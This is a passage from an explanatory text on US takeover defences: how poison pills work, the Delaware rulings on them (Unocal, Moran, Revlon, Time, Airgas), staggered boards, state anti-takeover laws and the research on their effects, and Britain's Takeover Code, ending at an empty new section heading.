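The board begins by declaring a dividend of one right for each share. It needs no shareholder vote, so it can adopt a pill at very short notice. At first the rights are worth almost nothing. They transfer with the shares, and each lets its holder buy a small fraction of a share of preferred stock at an exercise price typically three to five times the price of an ordinary share.

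That changes when someone acquires more than a set fraction of the company, today usually 10% to 15%. Each right then "flips in", which means its holder can pay the exercise price and receive ordinary shares worth twice as much. The contract behind the pill voids the buyer's own rights, so the buyer gets nothing.

*The Evolution of the Poison Pill* (Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares trading at $50 and a pill with a $100 exercise price and a 20% threshold. Once a buyer reaches 20%, the holders of the other 80 million shares can pay $100 per right for four shares worth $200 at the $50 price. If they all do so, the company issues 320 million new shares and takes in $8 billion. The buyer's 20 million shares are then only 4.8% of the company, and their value has fallen from $1 billion to about $619 million.

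The other shareholders gain the $381 million that the buyer loses. They pay $25 for each new share, and every share is then worth about $31. Any shareholder who doesn't use the rights is diluted as much as the buyer, so they all have a reason to pay. But many would struggle to raise $100 for every $50 share they own, and a company worth $5 billion has little use for another $8 billion in cash. For these reasons, pills since the late 1980s have usually let the board exchange each right for one new share at no charge. The last column below applies Anderson's figures to such an exchange.

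| | Before the trigger | After a flip-in | After an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence | 100 million | 420 million | 180 million |
| Value of the company | $5 billion | $13 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of each share | $50 | $31 | $28 |
| Buyer's stake | 20% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| Value of the buyer's stake | $1 billion | $619 million | $556 million |

The exchange leaves the buyer with a larger stake but costs the buyer more, because the other shareholders pay nothing for their new shares.

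Until someone crosses the threshold, the board can redeem the rights, cancelling them for a nominal payment. A buyer whom the directors favor can then acquire the company without triggering the pill. The board loses this power once someone crosses the threshold, or in some pills a short time later, so that a hostile buyer cannot take control first and cancel the rights afterwards.

A bidder who hopes to make $1 billion from a takeover might be willing to lose $400 million by triggering the pill. But that bidder would still own only a small part of the company, and the board could adopt a second pill and dilute the stake again. Versata is the only buyer known to have triggered a flip-in pill on purpose. In 2008 it crossed the threshold at Selectica, a software company that had set it at about 5% to protect a tax benefit. Trading in Selectica's shares stopped for a month while the company worked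 out who should receive the new ones. Open Casebook's *Moran v. Household International* compares the pill to mutually assured destruction, because boards adopt it hoping never to use it.

### Lipton's pill and Skadden's pill

Anderson traced the pill's development by comparing the texts of about 3,500 pills adopted up to 2022. He counted the words that differed between each pair of documents, then used a method for tracking epidemics to estimate which earlier pill each lawyer had copied. To test the approach, he first built a family tree without using the documents' dates. It placed the older document first in 69% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Individual links are therefore uncertain, but trade newsletters from the 1980s support the main branches.

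Lawyers usually credit the poison pill to Martin Lipton of the law firm Wachtell Lipton. In 1982 he designed a defence that gave shareholders a special preferred stock, but it complicated a company's accounts and few companies used it. In July 1984 he replaced the stock with rights, and the paper company Crown Zellerbach became the first to adopt them. At least 73% of the new version's text came word for word from a standard agreement for warrants, which are options that a company issues on its own shares.

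The 1984 pill had a "flip-over" but no flip-in. The flip-over let shareholders buy the bidder's shares at half price if the bidder merged with their company. This suited Lipton's purpose of stopping two-tier offers, because the second tier was a merger. But a buyer could take control and put off the merger, as the financier Sir James Goldsmith did at Crown Zellerbach in 1985. When Goldsmith deliberately crossed the threshold, the company lost the power to redeem the rights, which made it harder to bring in a friendlier buyer. Goldsmith paid about $1 a share less than he had originally offered.

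Lawyers at Skadden Arps, Wachtell's main rival, dealt with this weakness. They had been fighting the pill in court, but in December 1985 they helped write one for the shipping company Sea-Land with a flip-in that took effect as soon as anyone crossed the ownership threshold. Wachtell considered this legally risky, and judges applying other states' laws struck down some early flip-ins. In seven weeks of early 1986, all 22 of Skadden's new pills had a flip-in and none of Wachtell's 14 did. By the end of 1988, every new pill had one. More modern pills descend from Sea-Land's text than from Wachtell's later versions, so Anderson considers the pill the joint work of two competitors.

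### How Delaware's judges closed the sale route

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled on the pill's legality while it was also working out how directors may respond to hostile bids in general. It took up *Unocal*, *Moran* and *Revlon* within seven months, and the three cases gave takeover law a new vocabulary (Thompson, 2025).

In *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the oil company Unocal to exclude a hostile bidder from a share buyback. Unocal had offered the buyback in response to a two-tier bid by T. Boone Pickens's company, Mesa, but refused to buy any of Mesa's shares. Its directors reasoned that each share bought from Mesa would displace one from another shareholder, and that Unocal would in effect be financing the bid against itself. The ruling mattered for the pill because a flip-in also treats one shareholder worse than the rest.

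*Unocal* also set the test for takeover defences. Directors facing a hostile bid may be trying to save their jobs, so the usual presumption in their favour isn't enough. They have to show that they had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. A defence also fails if it is coercive or makes a takeover impossible. *Defusing the Nuclear Weapon of Corporate Governance* (2022) notes that judges have used the test to strike down relatively few pills.

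Household International, which owned a lender, a car rental business and a grocery chain, adopted Lipton's early pill in August 1984 by a vote of 14 directors to 2, although nobody had bid for the company. One of its directors, John Moran, chaired its largest shareholder and had discussed a leveraged buyout of Household. He sued, and the SEC supported him. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the pill as a legitimate business decision in *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985). The judges did not think it would prevent takeovers, partly because Goldsmith had just got around a similar one. They also thought a shareholder kept below 20% of the shares could still win a proxy fight. They warned that directors facing an actual bid could not arbitrarily refuse to redeem the rights.

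Anderson argues that this ruling in effect handed the writing of Delaware's takeover law to private lawyers. Delaware had no anti-takeover statute in force. The US Supreme Court had struck down an earlier generation of such laws, and a new one needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber of the state legislature, so eight of the 21 senators could block it. By approving a contract, the judges could restrict takeovers without openly making policy, and lawyers could then correct the contract's faults as they found them.

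His main evidence is how the pill spread. The first pills were public documents that any law firm could copy, but in 1984 only two companies that Wachtell did not advise adopted one. After *Moran*, adoptions surged, and by 1995 more than 1,700 companies had a pill. The takeover lawyer Arthur Fleischer said in 1985 that it was "like someone had passed legislation".

Anderson is convincing about the effect of the ruling but less so about the judges' intentions. He reports that the judges seem to have approved the pill partly because they thought it was weak, which is odd if they wanted to let lawyers stop takeovers. Lawyers also dislike giving clients an untested contract, which gave them a simpler reason to wait for the ruling.

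In *Revlon* (1986), the cosmetics company's board had agreed to sell to a buyout firm it preferred to the hostile bidder, Ronald Perelman. The judges ruled that once a company is for sale, its directors' duty narrows to getting the best price reasonably available. A board may therefore use a pill to gain time for an auction, but not to favour a lower bidder.

That left open what happens when the directors don't want to sell at all. In 1988 William Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ordered the conglomerate Interco to redeem its pill. Its board preferred a restructuring that it valued at about $2 a share more than a cash bid for the whole company. Allen accepted that the directors were sincere, but held that once a board has had time to arrange an alternative, a pill has usually served its purpose and the shareholders should be free to choose.

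The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this approach a year later. Time, the magazine publisher, was planning to combine with Warner when Paramount offered cash for all of Time's shares. The judges held that Time was not for sale, so its directors could stick to their long-term plan. They also accepted that shareholders might take Paramount's cash "in ignorance or a mistaken belief" about the benefits of the Warner deal. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman had named this danger "substantive coercion" but wanted judges to examine such claims closely, and one of the professors later complained that the court had adopted the phrase without the substance.

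The *Time* case wasn't about a pill, but it changed what a board has to prove to keep one. The two-tier offers that Lipton had set out to stop pressured shareholders to sell. After *Time*, directors could treat even a plain cash offer as a threat because shareholders might mistakenly accept it.

### The election route

Shareholders could still replace the directors and have the new board redeem the pill. Some lawyers tried to block this route with a "dead hand" pill, which let only the directors already in office, or successors they approved, redeem the rights. Mentor Graphics bid for Quickturn, a maker of equipment for testing chip designs, and began a proxy fight. Quickturn's board then adopted a milder version, which would have stopped a newly elected board from redeeming the pill in Mentor's favour for six months.

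In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court struck this provision down because it deprived the new directors of powers that state law gives every board. According to Anderson, dead hand provisions then disappeared from Delaware companies' pills.

A pill can also obstruct an election if it stops shareholders from cooperating. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick struck down a pill at the pipeline company Williams, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed her ruling. The pill had a 5% ownership trigger and could treat shareholders who knowingly acted in parallel as a single holder. Boards still use pills against activist funds, but they now have to justify terms this extreme.

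The election route is much slower if the company has a staggered board. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002) point out in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* that the bidder has to wait at least a year and win two elections far apart. Meanwhile, it has to keep its financing in place, and shareholders have to support a purchase that may never happen.

In *The Powerful Anti-takeover Force of Staggered Boards* (NBER, 2002), Bebchuk and colleagues studied the hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000. They called a staggered board "effective" if a bidder could not get around it, for instance by adding seats or dismissing directors mid-term. No bidder won control of such a board through elections in those five years, and 61% of targets with one stayed independent, compared with 34% of other targets.

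A board needs shareholders' approval to add staggered terms to the company's charter, which makes this defence look more democratic than the pill. But Bebchuk and colleagues also found that most companies had staggered their boards before the courts made the combination with a pill so powerful. The shareholders who approved those terms had agreed only to a modest delay in replacing directors, not to let those directors block a sale of the company.

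### Airgas and "just say no"

Airgas, which sold gas in cylinders, had both a pill and a staggered board when the larger gas company Air Products tried to buy it. Air Products made a public offer of $60 a share in February 2010 and had raised it to a "best and final" $70 by December. It offered cash for every share and had arranged the financing. Airgas's directors wanted at least $78. They assumed the shares would trade at around $60 without a bid and added a 30% premium, whereas $70 was a premium of about 17%. Airgas had nearly 84 million shares, so the two sides were about $670 million apart.

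In September 2010 Airgas shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates to the board. Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive, was one of the directors who lost. Eight days later the board created a tenth seat and gave it to him.

The new directors then sided with the old ones. They asked for another investment bank's opinion, and that bank also found $70 inadequate. When the board met to consider the final offer, one of Air Products' own nominees said, "We have to protect the pill." The new directors' agreement is the best evidence that Airgas's directors weren't just trying to keep their jobs. It also shows a risk of pursuing a takeover by electing new directors, since directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, whoever nominated them. Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011) suggests that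 Air Products might have succeeded if its candidates had committed to redeeming the pill.

Air Products asked the Court of Chancery to order the pill's removal, but the court's head, William Chandler, refused. In Chandler (2011), *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*, he wrote that he personally thought the pill had served its purpose. Airgas's directors had had more time to make their case than any board in earlier Delaware pill litigation, and the shareholders had all the information they needed. But Chandler believed that *Time* and a similar ruling from 1995 required him to accept a low price as a threat.

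The threat also depended on who owned Airgas by then. Merger arbitrageurs, who buy a target's shares in the hope that the bid will succeed, held a majority. The directors argued that these traders would accept $70 for a quick profit, so the majority's willingness to sell became grounds for letting the board keep the pill.

Chandler insisted that a board cannot "just say no". It must convince a judge that it acted in good faith, investigated properly and identified a real threat. Anderson nonetheless reads the case as letting boards say no, perhaps indefinitely. Both descriptions are accurate, but Anderson's is the better guide to what a bidder can expect. A board of mostly independent directors that hires reputable bankers should pass Chandler's test, and the judge will not then decide whether the price is fair.

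Air Products could only wait eight months for the next annual election or call a special meeting and remove the whole board with 67% of the votes, according to Quimbee's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*. The directors held about 11% of the shares, so without their support Air Products would have needed three-quarters of the rest. It gave up instead, and Airgas stayed independent until Air Liquide, a French competitor, bought it in 2016 for $143 a share.

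### Whether pills help shareholders

Airgas's shareholders did well from the refusal. The shares rose from $70 in early 2011 to $143 in 2016, a gain of about 14% a year before dividends, which beat the stock market. The pill had also helped the board push Air Products to raise its offer from $60 to $70. But many of the shareholders who wanted to accept $70 in 2011 had probably sold long before 2016. And one success can't show that boards are usually right to refuse.

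The bargaining argument applies more widely. A board with a pill can name a price and hold out for it, which scattered shareholders can't do. In the earlier example of the badly run company, the bidder offered $50 for $40 shares but could have afforded $57. If every bid would succeed at $50 without a pill, shareholders gain $10 a share. With a pill, they gain $17 if the directors use it to get $57, and nothing if the directors refuse any price. On these figures, the pill makes shareholders better off on average as long as it blocks fewer than about 41% of bids and the rest succeed at $57.

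The pill also protects shareholders from two-tier offers, which was Lipton's original argument for it. That argument is strong, but it doesn't justify letting a board block an all-cash offer for every share.

Defenders of the board's veto point to the company's long-term plans. Directors may know about products or contracts that they can't yet disclose, and a temporarily low share price lets a bidder buy the company cheaply. Allen, who had ordered Interco to redeem its pill, also wrote that "a corporation is not a New England town meeting", because the law gives directors the job of managing it. Leo Strine, a later Delaware judge, asked why the law presumes that shareholders are competent to buy shares but not to decide when to sell them. His question is hard to answer in a case like *Airgas*, where the directors had spent a year explaining their plans. It has less force in the first weeks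 of a bid, when shareholders may know only the price.

Economists tried to settle the matter by studying how share prices moved when companies adopted pills. Anderson recounts that several studies in the 1980s found small falls, especially at companies investors already saw as likely targets. In 1995 Robert Comment and William Schwert found that pills raised takeover premiums and did not systematically deter takeovers. Together, these results are weak and conflicting.

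The law professor John Coates explained why studies of how pills affect share prices may find little. Since any board can adopt a pill almost overnight, a company without one has a "shadow pill" in reserve. Investors who understand this will not mark the shares down much when the board formally adopts one. Comparing companies with and without pills therefore measures the effect of formal adoption, while every company's share price already reflects its board's power to block a bid. Adopting a pill may also lead investors to suspect that a bid is coming, which would push the price up.

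Staggered boards are a better comparison because a company cannot adopt one overnight. If the bargaining argument were right, targets with staggered boards should sell for more. Harvard Law School's *Study suggests staggered boards hurt shareholders* reports that Bebchuk and colleagues found no such benefit in negotiated acquisitions. They estimated that an effective staggered board cost a target's shareholders 8% to 10% of the company's value, and that shareholders lost money even where most directors were independent.

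In *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, the takeover lawyer Mark Gordon mocked the idea that anyone should be shocked that defences work. He is right that staying independent is not a loss in itself. The estimated loss of value is stronger evidence of harm, but it comes from five years of bids, most of them during a stock market boom.

Alma Cohen and Charles Wang tested the same question with two rulings from the Airgas fight. In 2010 Airgas's shareholders voted to hold the next annual meeting in January, only four months after the previous one, which would have greatly shortened Air Products' wait. Chandler upheld the change in October, and the Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in November. The rulings first weakened and then restored staggered boards at other Delaware companies, without any decision by those companies' directors. Their share price movements suggested that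 investors thought staggered boards reduced value. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov objected that some versions of the analysis gave statistically insignificant results. Cohen and Wang replied in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value* (2017) that the findings held up under a wide range of further tests.

The evidence is therefore stronger against the combination of a pill and a staggered board than against the pill alone. If all the directors face election every year, a bidder can ask shareholders to elect candidates who promise to redeem the pill and approve a merger. Shareholders then decide on the bid as a group, much as Bebchuk and Hart recommended. They may have to wait up to a year for the vote, and the bidder has to pay for a proxy fight in addition to buying the company. Jones Day noted in 2011 that the number of companies with staggered boards was falling rapidly.

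## State anti-takeover laws, and Britain's opposite rule

Managers turned to state legislators as well as their lawyers for protection from bidders, and the legislators passed more than a hundred laws against hostile takeovers. Congress had already regulated tender offers in 1968, with a law that was supposed to favour neither side.

### The Williams Act

Some bidders in the 1960s made "Saturday night specials", brief, high-priced offers that rewarded the shareholders who responded first. In 1965 Senator Harrison Williams introduced a bill to prevent "industrial sabotage" of "proud old companies". That bill favoured managers, but Congress intended the Williams Act of 1968 to be neutral, according to a letter in the archive of the SEC Historical Society (1985).

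The Act gave anyone who acquired more than 10% of a listed company's shares ten days to disclose who they were, how much they owned and whether they wanted control. Congress lowered the threshold to 5% in 1970, and the SEC cut the deadline to five business days in 2024. Tender offers originally had to stay open for at least ten days, and the minimum is now 20 business days. Shareholders who accept an offer can withdraw their shares for a time. If shareholders offer more shares than the bidder wants, the bidder must buy the same proportion of the shares each one offered. The target's managers can sue over false or misleading disclosures.

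Manne complained in 1967 that the bill would "raise the cost of acquiring corporate control". Among other things, he objected to the rule that a bidder who raises its price must also pay the higher price to shareholders who accepted earlier. Suppose a bidder for the $40 company needs 51 million shares, gets 40 million at $50, and then has to offer $54 for the other 11 million. The extra $4 a share costs the bidder $44 million without the rule and $204 million with it.

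Manne compared the right to withdraw to a put, an option to sell at a fixed price, which the bidder has to give every shareholder for free. Shareholders can hold the bidder to its $50 if the market falls and back out if it rises. He thought the duty to disclose business plans might do the most damage. Competitors can read the plans, and shareholders may sue a bidder who later departs from them, whereas existing managers can change their own plans almost at will.

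In a 1987 volume from the Centre for Independent Studies, Jarrell and two SEC colleagues reported that the average takeover premium rose from about 25% before the Act to about 52% after it, while the gains of bidders' shareholders fell from about 9% to less than 6%. Disclosure and delay gave rival bidders time to appear, which helps explain the higher premiums. But higher bidding costs also discourage the least profitable bids first, so the average premium on the remaining bids could rise without any shareholder getting a better deal. Shareholders whose companies no longer attracted a bid would be worse off.

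The evidence for the abuse that worried Congress was weak. If bidders had been rushing shareholders into selling and then looting the company, the shares that weren't sold to them should have lost value. One study that Jarrell and his colleagues cite found that after successful offers these shares were worth 36% more than before the announcement. The shareholders who kept them seem to have shared in the gains from the takeover, like the free riders Grossman and Hart described.

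The Act did not stop hostile takeovers for long. According to *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Solomon, 2014), 40% of successful takeovers were hostile in 1967 and only 8.3% in 1969, but the share rose again to a peak of nearly 29% in the 1970s.

### Why the first state laws fell and the next ones stood

By 1982, 38 states had adopted much tougher laws. Karpoff and Wittry (2015) describe the usual provisions in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*. A bidder had to tell the target and a state official about its offer 10 to 30 days before announcing it, which gave the managers time to prepare a defence. The target could demand a hearing, and in 22 states the official could ask a court to block the offer. Under some laws, bidders could be imprisoned for breaking the procedures. Nearly all of the laws exempted offers that the target's board supported.

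The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* in June 1982. The main issue was whether one state could interfere with a national market, since Illinois officials could prevent shareholders anywhere in the country from selling to an out-of-state bidder. The justices wrote six opinions. Only three agreed that the Williams Act overrode the state law, but five agreed that the law burdened interstate commerce too heavily. The ruling effectively invalidated the other 37 states' laws as well.

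States could still decide what rights came with shares in companies incorporated there. Legislators therefore stopped trying to regulate the offer and began to regulate what a buyer could do with the shares. Indiana, for example, barred a large buyer from voting its new shares without the other shareholders' consent. In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that it served the Williams Act's aims by letting shareholders judge an offer collectively. Bebchuk and Hart later favoured a shareholder vote on bids for a similar reason.

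Many other state laws gave shareholders no such vote. Wisconsin's law barred a hostile buyer from merging with the target for three years. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that the law was constitutional. Frank Easterbrook, by then a judge, wrote the opinion and made it plain that he thought the law unwise. Karpoff and Wittry count at least 153 laws of the five main types, adopted by 43 states after 1982.

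### What each law does to a bidder

A control share law, like Indiana's, takes away the votes on a buyer's shares once its stake crosses a threshold, often 20%. The buyer gets them back only if the holders of a majority of the disinterested shares vote in favour. Suppose the buyer owns 30 million of a company's 100 million shares and managers own 10 million. In a state that excludes both from the vote, the buyer needs the support of just over 30 million of the remaining 60 million. The law may be a weak obstacle if merger arbitrageurs, who want the bid to succeed, have bought a large share of those 60 million. Some states therefore also deny a vote to anyone who bought shares after the bidder did.

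Fair price laws target two-tier offers. A bidder who pays $100 a share for control must generally pay at least $100 a share in the later merger, unless the board or a very large majority of shareholders agrees to less. The bidder in Prentice's example could not offer $50 for the second half of the company. An all-cash bid at a single price is largely unaffected, so these laws address the pressure to sell without giving the board a general veto.

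A business combination law bars a hostile buyer from merging with the target for some years, usually three to five, without the board's consent. The buyer can own and vote a majority of the shares in the meantime. But in the earlier leveraged buyout, the merger made the company responsible for the $4.2 billion of debt. Without a merger, the debt stays with a shell company that owns only the target's shares, and its lenders rank behind all of the target's creditors, so they may refuse to lend. The delay also brings back part of the free-rider problem.

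Constituency laws let directors weigh the interests of employees, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders. A board could reject a bid of $50 a share for stock trading at $40 because the bidder planned to close a factory, and shareholders would find it harder to challenge the decision in court. In principle, this could prevent the broken promises that worried Shleifer and Summers. However, these laws generally give employees no right to sue, so the directors decide whose interests count. They could use the factory as an excuse to keep their own jobs.

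Pennsylvania passed a profit-disgorgement law in 1990. Someone who acquires 20% of a company's votes, or announces that they intend to seek control, and then sells shares within 18 months may have to hand the profit to the company. Pickens made this kind of profit at Gulf by selling his stake to a richer buyer. The law discourages greenmail, but it also makes a toehold much less useful, because bidders often rely on the profit from selling it to cover their costs if a rival wins.

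A sixth kind of law confirms that poison pills are legal. Courts had rejected pills at companies from New York, New Jersey, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado and Virginia, and each of these states soon passed a law to permit them. In all, 29 states passed such laws. Delaware didn't need one, because its Supreme Court had already approved the pill in *Moran*.

### Delaware's section 203

Delaware adopted its business combination law, section 203 of its corporate code, in 1988. It applies to anyone who acquires 15% of a company's voting shares without the board's prior approval. For three years, the law bars that buyer from merging with the company and restricts other deals between them, such as large asset sales to the buyer.

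The buyer can escape the ban by going from below 15% of the shares to at least 85% in a single transaction. The 85% excludes shares held by directors who are also officers, and by employee stock plans whose members cannot decide confidentially whether to accept the offer. Suppose these excluded holders own 10 million of the company's 100 million shares. The buyer needs 85% of the other 90 million, or 76.5 million. An investor friendly to management who owns 14 million of those shares can block the buyer by refusing to sell, since that leaves only 76 million.

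Jarrell wrote in 1992 that many companies had taken this opportunity by placing more than 15% of their stock in friendly hands. Polaroid, for instance, put about 14% into an employee stock plan in 1988 while Shamrock Holdings was trying to buy the company. The plan's shares counted towards the 85% because its members could decide for themselves whether to sell, but employees who feared for their jobs were unlikely to do so.

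Another exception to the ban allows a merger if the board and the holders of two-thirds of the shares the buyer doesn't own approve it. A bidder can also stay below 15%, replace the directors in a proxy fight, and get the new board's approval before buying more.

When bidders challenged section 203 in 1988, federal judges upheld it partly because they believed hostile bids still had a meaningful chance of success. Guhan Subramanian and colleagues tested that belief in 2010 by examining 60 hostile bids that were subject to the law between 1988 and 2008. They found that no bidder in the last nineteen years had gone from below 15% to above 85%. This is strong evidence that the exception has little practical use. It is weaker evidence of how many takeovers the law prevented, because most of those bidders also faced a poison pill. Delaware left section 203 in place when it amended its corporate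 code in 2025.

### Boeing and other sponsors

On 28 July 1987 Pickens's company, Mesa, announced plans to buy $15 million of Boeing's stock. The next day the press reported that legislators in Washington State, where Boeing had its headquarters, would consider a law to protect the company. They met in a special session and passed a business combination law within two weeks of the announcement.

Boeing's case was unusual mainly for its speed. Karpoff and Wittry cite a survey that found that particular companies had promoted 49 laws in 23 states, usually because they faced a bid or a rumour of one. Executives of the bus company Greyhound wrote Arizona's law, and the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. Legislators had reason to help, since a large employer's workers and managers vote in the state, while most of its shareholders live elsewhere. Manne had suspected that the Williams Act came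 about in a similar way, after ousted chief executives or their bankers complained to their congressmen.

The legal scholar Roberta Romano found that states passed most of these laws at the request of one company rather than a broad coalition of local companies. The laws also covered other companies that had done nothing to get them, so economists could study what happened at those companies when their managers became safer from takeovers.

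### The quiet life

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known study of this kind, *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, in 2003. They used data on American factories from 1976 to 1995 and relied on states having adopted business combination laws in different years. If wages rose by 5% at companies covered by a new law and by 4% at other companies, their method would attribute the difference of one percentage point to the law. A company is subject to the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its factories are, so researchers can compare two factories in the same town whose owners are under different laws. This separates the effect of the law from that of the local economy.

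After a state passed a business combination law, the companies it covered raised wages, closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones. Their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers who felt safe preferred a quiet life and avoided difficult decisions, such as closing a plant or confronting workers over pay.

The fall in new factories fits poorly with Jensen's theory of free cash flow, in which managers without outside pressure build too much. The fall in productivity is relevant to the argument about broken promises. If takeovers only moved money from workers to shareholders, protection from takeovers should have moved some of it back without making the factories less productive.

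### What the critics found

Karpoff and Wittry object that the study wrongly treats the years before a business combination law as a time when managers were exposed to takeovers. Until 1982, 90% of the companies these laws covered had been under one of the tough early state laws. In Massachusetts, for example, companies had strong protection from 1976 to 1982, got a control share law in 1987, and came under a business combination law only in 1989. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1989 ignores these earlier changes in protection.

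To see how much this mattered, Karpoff and Wittry generated artificial data in which only the early laws had any effect. Tests that included only business combination laws still found a significant effect in 52% of runs, when chance alone should have produced one in about 10%. On average, the estimated effect was also in the wrong direction.

They then reran the usual tests on real companies, using seven measures, including profitability, investment and debt. Business combination laws appeared to affect all seven. After they controlled for other state laws, important court rulings and the companies that had lobbied for protection, the effect was no longer significant for four. Among companies that already had their own takeover defences, it was insignificant for all seven. The published version, *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018), makes the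 same general argument.

The results for patents were similar. Julian Atanassov had found that companies produced fewer patents after business combination laws. Using his data and their own controls, Karpoff and Wittry found this decline only among the few companies that had lobbied for the laws. Those companies may already have differed from the rest, for example because their poor performance had attracted a bidder. However, laws confirming that poison pills were legal were still associated with fewer patents.

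The law professors Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan made the more basic criticism that state laws hardly matter once boards can use pills. A pill stops a hostile buyer at 10% or 15% of the shares, so the buyer never gets far enough for section 203 to apply. If the bidder persuades the directors to cancel the pill, or replaces them, the board can approve the deal under section 203 at the same time. Catan and Kahan also found coding errors in the economists' work and showed that three of the studies gave different results under reasonable changes to the method.

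This argument is persuasive for companies whose boards were clearly allowed to use a pill, but weaker where the pill's legality was in doubt, as it was in several states until legislators intervened. Share prices partly fit this distinction. Karpoff and Wittry cite a 1989 study in which shares fell by an average of about 0.5% over two days on news of a business combination law, and by 1.1% on news of a law permitting pills. Shares in companies with their own defences barely reacted to state laws.

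Cain and colleagues tested whether the laws reduced hostile takeovers, using 16 laws and court rulings from between 1965 and 2013. In their 2014 draft, successful hostile takeovers became less likely after business combination laws but more likely after states approved the pill. They suggested that clearer rules might help bidders plan. Their published 2017 version found no discernible effect from either kind of law, but found that fair price laws reduced hostile takeovers. Because the results changed so much between versions, they are a poor basis for confident claims about any single law.

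The draft also points out that business combination laws covered no companies before 1985 but by 1990 covered more than 95% of the stock market by value. After that, hardly any uncovered companies were left for comparison, a problem that better statistics can't easily solve.

The most recent research has not settled the matter. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, applied current statistical methods to the standard approach and found little evidence that the laws consistently affected what companies did. *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) concentrates on the laws that permit pills, on the grounds that they strengthened every board's power to adopt one, whether or not it had already done so. An earlier paper with the same design, by Martijn Cremers and colleagues, found that such laws raised the value of companies, especially innovative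 ones. That finding is hard to reconcile with the drop in patents that Karpoff and Wittry found.

The early state laws probably deterred bidders. Boards did not yet have poison pills, and studies from the time found fewer hostile bids and higher premiums, which averaged 73% at the companies these laws covered. The later laws seem to have added little at companies that could already use a pill. Bertrand and Mullainathan may still be right that managers take it easier when they feel safe from takeover, but business combination laws are too poor a measure of that safety to show it. Karpoff and Wittry, surveying the wider research on takeover defences, conclude that the costs and benefits differ between companies and change over a company's life, so large positive and negative effects may average out to near zero.

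### Britain's rule against frustrating a bid

British directors have no comparable veto. Under the Takeover Code, once a board has received a bid, or has reason to believe one is imminent, it may not do anything to frustrate the bid without shareholders' approval. It cannot issue a large block of new shares, sell an important division, or use a poison pill to put the bidder off. Directors can still tell shareholders that the price is too low, publish forecasts to support their case, and look for a better offer.

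Easterbrook and Fischel had proposed an even stricter rule for American companies, under which managers would have to remain entirely passive. In the Centre for Independent Studies volume, Manne thought managers would respond by asking for higher pay in return for the greater risk, or for a "golden parachute", a payment they receive if they lose their jobs in a takeover.

The Code also restricts bidders more tightly than American law does. Anyone who acquires 30% of a company's votes must normally offer to buy all the other shares for cash, at no less than the highest price they paid in the previous year. That rules out a two-tier offer like U.S. Steel's bid for Marathon. After a bid succeeds, it must stay open for at least two more weeks, so shareholders can wait for the result before deciding whether to sell, and nobody has to accept a poor offer for fear of ending up in an unwanted minority.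 But this protection also makes it easier to hold out, and the bidder can force out the remaining shareholders only after buying 90% of the shares it bid for.

The British rules let shareholders decide on a bid but don't ensure that they decide well. Under these rules, Airgas's directors could have argued for a higher price, but they couldn't have used a pill to keep shareholders from accepting Air Products' offer. Merger arbitrageurs held most of the stock, so the bid would probably have succeeded, and the sellers would have missed the later rise in the share price.

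The same worry arose in Britain when the American food company Kraft bought Cadbury in 2010, after short-term traders had bought a large part of Cadbury's stock. Some critics wanted to deny votes to recent buyers or require more than a simple majority for control. The Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, rejected both ideas. In 2011, however, it began generally requiring a potential bidder to make a firm offer or withdraw within 28 days of being named, to better protect targets from prolonged uncertainty. Since February 2025 the Code has applied to a narrower group of companies, essentially those with shares that trade in the UK or recently did, with a two-year transition for some others.

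### Who wrote the rules

In *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers, and Why?* (2007), John Armour and David Skeel argue that the United States and Britain, despite similar stock markets and legal traditions, adopted such different takeover rules because different groups wrote them.

British boards resisted some of the first hostile bids in ways that angered investors. In the winter of 1958–59 the directors of British Aluminium agreed to sell a large block of new shares to the American company Alcoa, without first telling their shareholders about a rival approach from Tube Investments and Reynolds Metals. Tube Investments and Reynolds took their bid directly to the shareholders and won. The Bank of England encouraged the City of London's financial associations to agree on rules of conduct. Insurers, investment trusts and merchant banks took part, but industrial managers had little say.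 The group published its first guidelines in 1959, and the Code and the Panel followed in 1968.

Institutional investors owned shares in many companies, so they expected to receive bids repeatedly and did not want directors to block them. They were also few enough to organise, unlike the scattered shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad. The government was content to let the City regulate takeovers as long as the rules worked, and the Panel had no statutory basis until 2006.

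American investors were in a weaker position. Individuals still held most American shares when Britain adopted its Code, and regulation had long discouraged financial institutions from taking an active role in companies. The securities laws of the 1930s had also given a federal agency much of the job of regulating markets, leaving less room for investors to write their own rules. Takeover law came instead from Congress, state legislatures and the courts. Managers could use the company's money to lobby legislators and pay lawyers. Judges decided disputes as they arose, often after a board had already adopted a new defence.

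Armour and Skeel explain well why the Code took the form it did, but they may give it too much credit for keeping British boards weak, because ordinary company law also weakens them. British courts held in the 1960s that directors may not issue shares mainly to defeat a bid. Shareholders can dismiss any director by a simple majority at any time, even mid-term, and holders of 5% of the votes can require the company to call a meeting to do so. A staggered board would therefore give British directors little protection.

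## How shareholders challenge boards now

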